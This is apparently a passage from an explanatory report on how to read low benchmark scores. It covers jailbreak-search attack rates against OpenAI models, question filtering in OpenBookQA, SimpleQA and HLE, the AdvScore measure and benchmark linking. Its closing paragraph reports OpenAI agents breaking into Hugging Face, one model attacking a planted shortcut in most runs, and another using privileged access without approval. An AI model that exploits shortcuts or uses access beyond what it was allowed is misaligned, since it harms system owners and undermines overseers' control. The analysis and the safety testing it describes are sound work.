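The number of attempts alone can greatly change a success rate. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 44 percent of the time. With a 0.21 percent chance, at least one would succeed 3 percent of the time. Neither figure matches Gray Swan's result, so the attacks must differ, or repeated attempts must tend to succeed or fail together. Attacks succeed less often against Astra than against Sol on both tests, by a factor of about 18 on one and three on the other.

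Attacks also work best against the models they were developed on. For another test in the Astra card, OpenAI used programs that search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI had instructed these programs to defeat earlier GPT models, and says this is why GPT-5.5 and Sol scored lower than Astra, as expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which guards against Astra having learned the attacks but still leaves the older models at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would give each model the same number of attempts by attackers that had adapted to that model.

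### Comparing models with people

A low score looks worse when people do well on the same questions, and some benchmark makers keep only questions that people can answer. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions such as whether jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a hat would let the most heat through. Two simple programs, one that searched text and one that used word associations, both had to get each question wrong. Then at least four of five new crowd workers had to get it right. This last step removed 2,183 of 8,140 questions.

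Choosing only questions that one side gets right and the other gets wrong can make either side look superior. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, a person answers 800 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The person is right and the model wrong on about 120 questions. On a test made of those, the person scores 100 percent and the model zero. The model is right and the person wrong on about 170 others, and a test made of those would reverse the scores.

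Mihaylov and colleagues point out that if they had kept only questions that all five workers answered correctly, it would be wrong to claim that people score 100 percent. They still estimated human accuracy from the same five answers, subtracted 3 points for sampling error, and reported about 92 percent.

The bias in that estimate is probably small. Suppose people have a 97 percent chance of answering correctly on 71 percent of the candidate questions and a 40 percent chance on the rest, perhaps because those are badly written. About 73 percent of the questions would then survive the filtering, as in OpenBookQA. Human accuracy on the surviving questions would be 97 percent if calculated from the same answers used to filter them, and 95 percent if measured with new workers. On the full pool, people would score only 80 percent. Reusing the answers therefore inflates the human score by 2 points,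 while the filtering raises it by 15.

Mihaylov and colleagues note that the text-search program fails by design, and that existing science question-answering systems drew on similar sources. Those systems scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Simple neural networks trained on the new questions reached 48 percent, although one of them received only the answer options, without the question. Comparing people's 92 percent with the older systems' 25 percent would greatly exaggerate the gap between machines and people.

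People and models may also be tested under different conditions. GPT-4o scored 38.2 percent on SimpleQA from memory. To check the benchmark, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of its questions, and 94.4 percent of the answers matched the key. But the annotators could look things up, and the set already excluded questions on which two earlier annotators disagreed.

It is unclear which people would make a fair comparison for HLE. A chemist who got every chemistry question right and missed everything else would score 7 percent, less than o1. The exam's makers have in mind the combined knowledge of many specialists, but they give no score for specialists answering questions written by others. Students did work through samples of 200 questions in an audit, but its aim was to find errors, and it ended with the students and authors discussing the questions until everyone agreed.

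Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore, which requires answers from both people and models. They fit the curves of item response theory to all the answers together, so that people and models share one ability scale. For each question they then calculate

AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ).

The margin, μ, is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The bonus, κ, is larger for questions that separate strong from weak test takers. The discount, δ, is meant to penalize ambiguous questions and grows with the differences between human experts' estimated chances of answering correctly. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

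| Benchmark | AdvScore | Margin (μ) | Bonus (κ) | Discount (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

All four benchmarks were designed to be hard for models, and Sung and colleagues made one of them, AdvQA. Skilled models now beat skilled people on FM2 and Bamboogle, whose scores have been negative since 2022. TrickMe was the most adversarial in 2020 but then became much less so. A human score collected only when a benchmark came out wouldn't have shown whether newer models had overtaken people.

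The discount is less effective than intended, because δ is close to zero for ambiguous questions. An ambiguous question has a nearly flat curve, which gives every expert almost the same estimated chance of answering correctly. In the table, δ is largest for the two benchmarks that separate test takers best. Ambiguous questions do little harm anyway, because a flat curve also gives people and models almost the same chance, which makes the margin small.

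A more serious limit is that AdvScore places people and models on the same ability scale. If skilled people have a higher ability than skilled models, the formula puts them ahead on every question that favors stronger test takers. AdvScore can therefore show which group leads on a benchmark, but it can't identify a few questions on which the other group does better. It also can't correct for selection, so if the questions were chosen because the tested models failed them, it will underestimate those models' ability.

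### What would make a low score interpretable

The easiest improvement is to publish how many candidate items the makers discarded. SimpleQA kept a question if one model answer was wrong, so it included every question that an adversary (a model used to select the questions) got wrong. If an adversary's answers don't vary, its error rate on the candidates is its error rate on the benchmark multiplied by the share of candidates kept. For example, an adversary with a 60 percent error rate on the benchmark was wrong on 30 percent of the candidates if half were kept, and on 6 percent if a tenth were kept. Wei and colleagues don't report how many questions the annotators abandoned.

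This shortcut doesn't work when items were kept only if every adversary failed them, as with HLE's exact-answer questions, because each model also failed many of the discarded items. The makers would instead have to publish each model's results on the discarded items, or test the models on a random sample of the pool. A sample of 400 items gives a pass rate to within about 5 percentage points. OpenAI's simulation of ordinary traffic works in much the same way, with real conversations as the pool.

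To compare models with people, a benchmark should have specialists who didn't write the questions answer a random sample from their own field, using the same tools as the models and graded against the same answer key. Their score would also show how much of a model's shortfall comes from the questions. If specialists agreed with the key only 80 percent of the time, a model that scored 60 percent would be 40 points below a perfect score but only 20 points below the specialists.

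Another approach links a failure set to a general test through models scored on both. Epoch AI links many benchmarks this way in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assigns each model a single capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark then follows the curve that item response theory uses for single items.

Suppose the slope is 1 for both tests, and a model scores 90 percent on the general test and 5 percent on the failure set. The failure set is then 5.1 units harder. A newer model that scores 25 percent on the failure set should score about 98 percent on the general test, so a gain of 20 points on the failure set corresponds to a gain of about 8 points on the general test.

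The method assumes that one number describes a model's capability and that scores can reach 100 percent. HLE violates the second assumption because some of its answer keys are wrong. If the linking models are adversaries, selection also lowers their scores on the failure set. Suppose the first model would have scored 10 percent without its adversary penalty. The failure set is then only 4.4 units harder, and the newer model should score about 96 percent on the general test, with twice as many errors as the first calculation predicted. The four models in HLE's opening figure would therefore be a poor choice for linking it to MMLU, and models from outside the screening would be better.

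### What a low score shows by itself

Without any of this information, a low score still proves that the tested models make a certain kind of error. GPT-4o was marked wrong on about 2,630 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty. Even if GPT-4o was right on all of those, about 2,500 of its answers were false, however the questions were selected. Developers can study these errors, and users have reason to check answers about obscure dates or names.

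A good score on a failure set doesn't show that a model will avoid similar failures elsewhere. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding system. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. In a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, although it received about 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.
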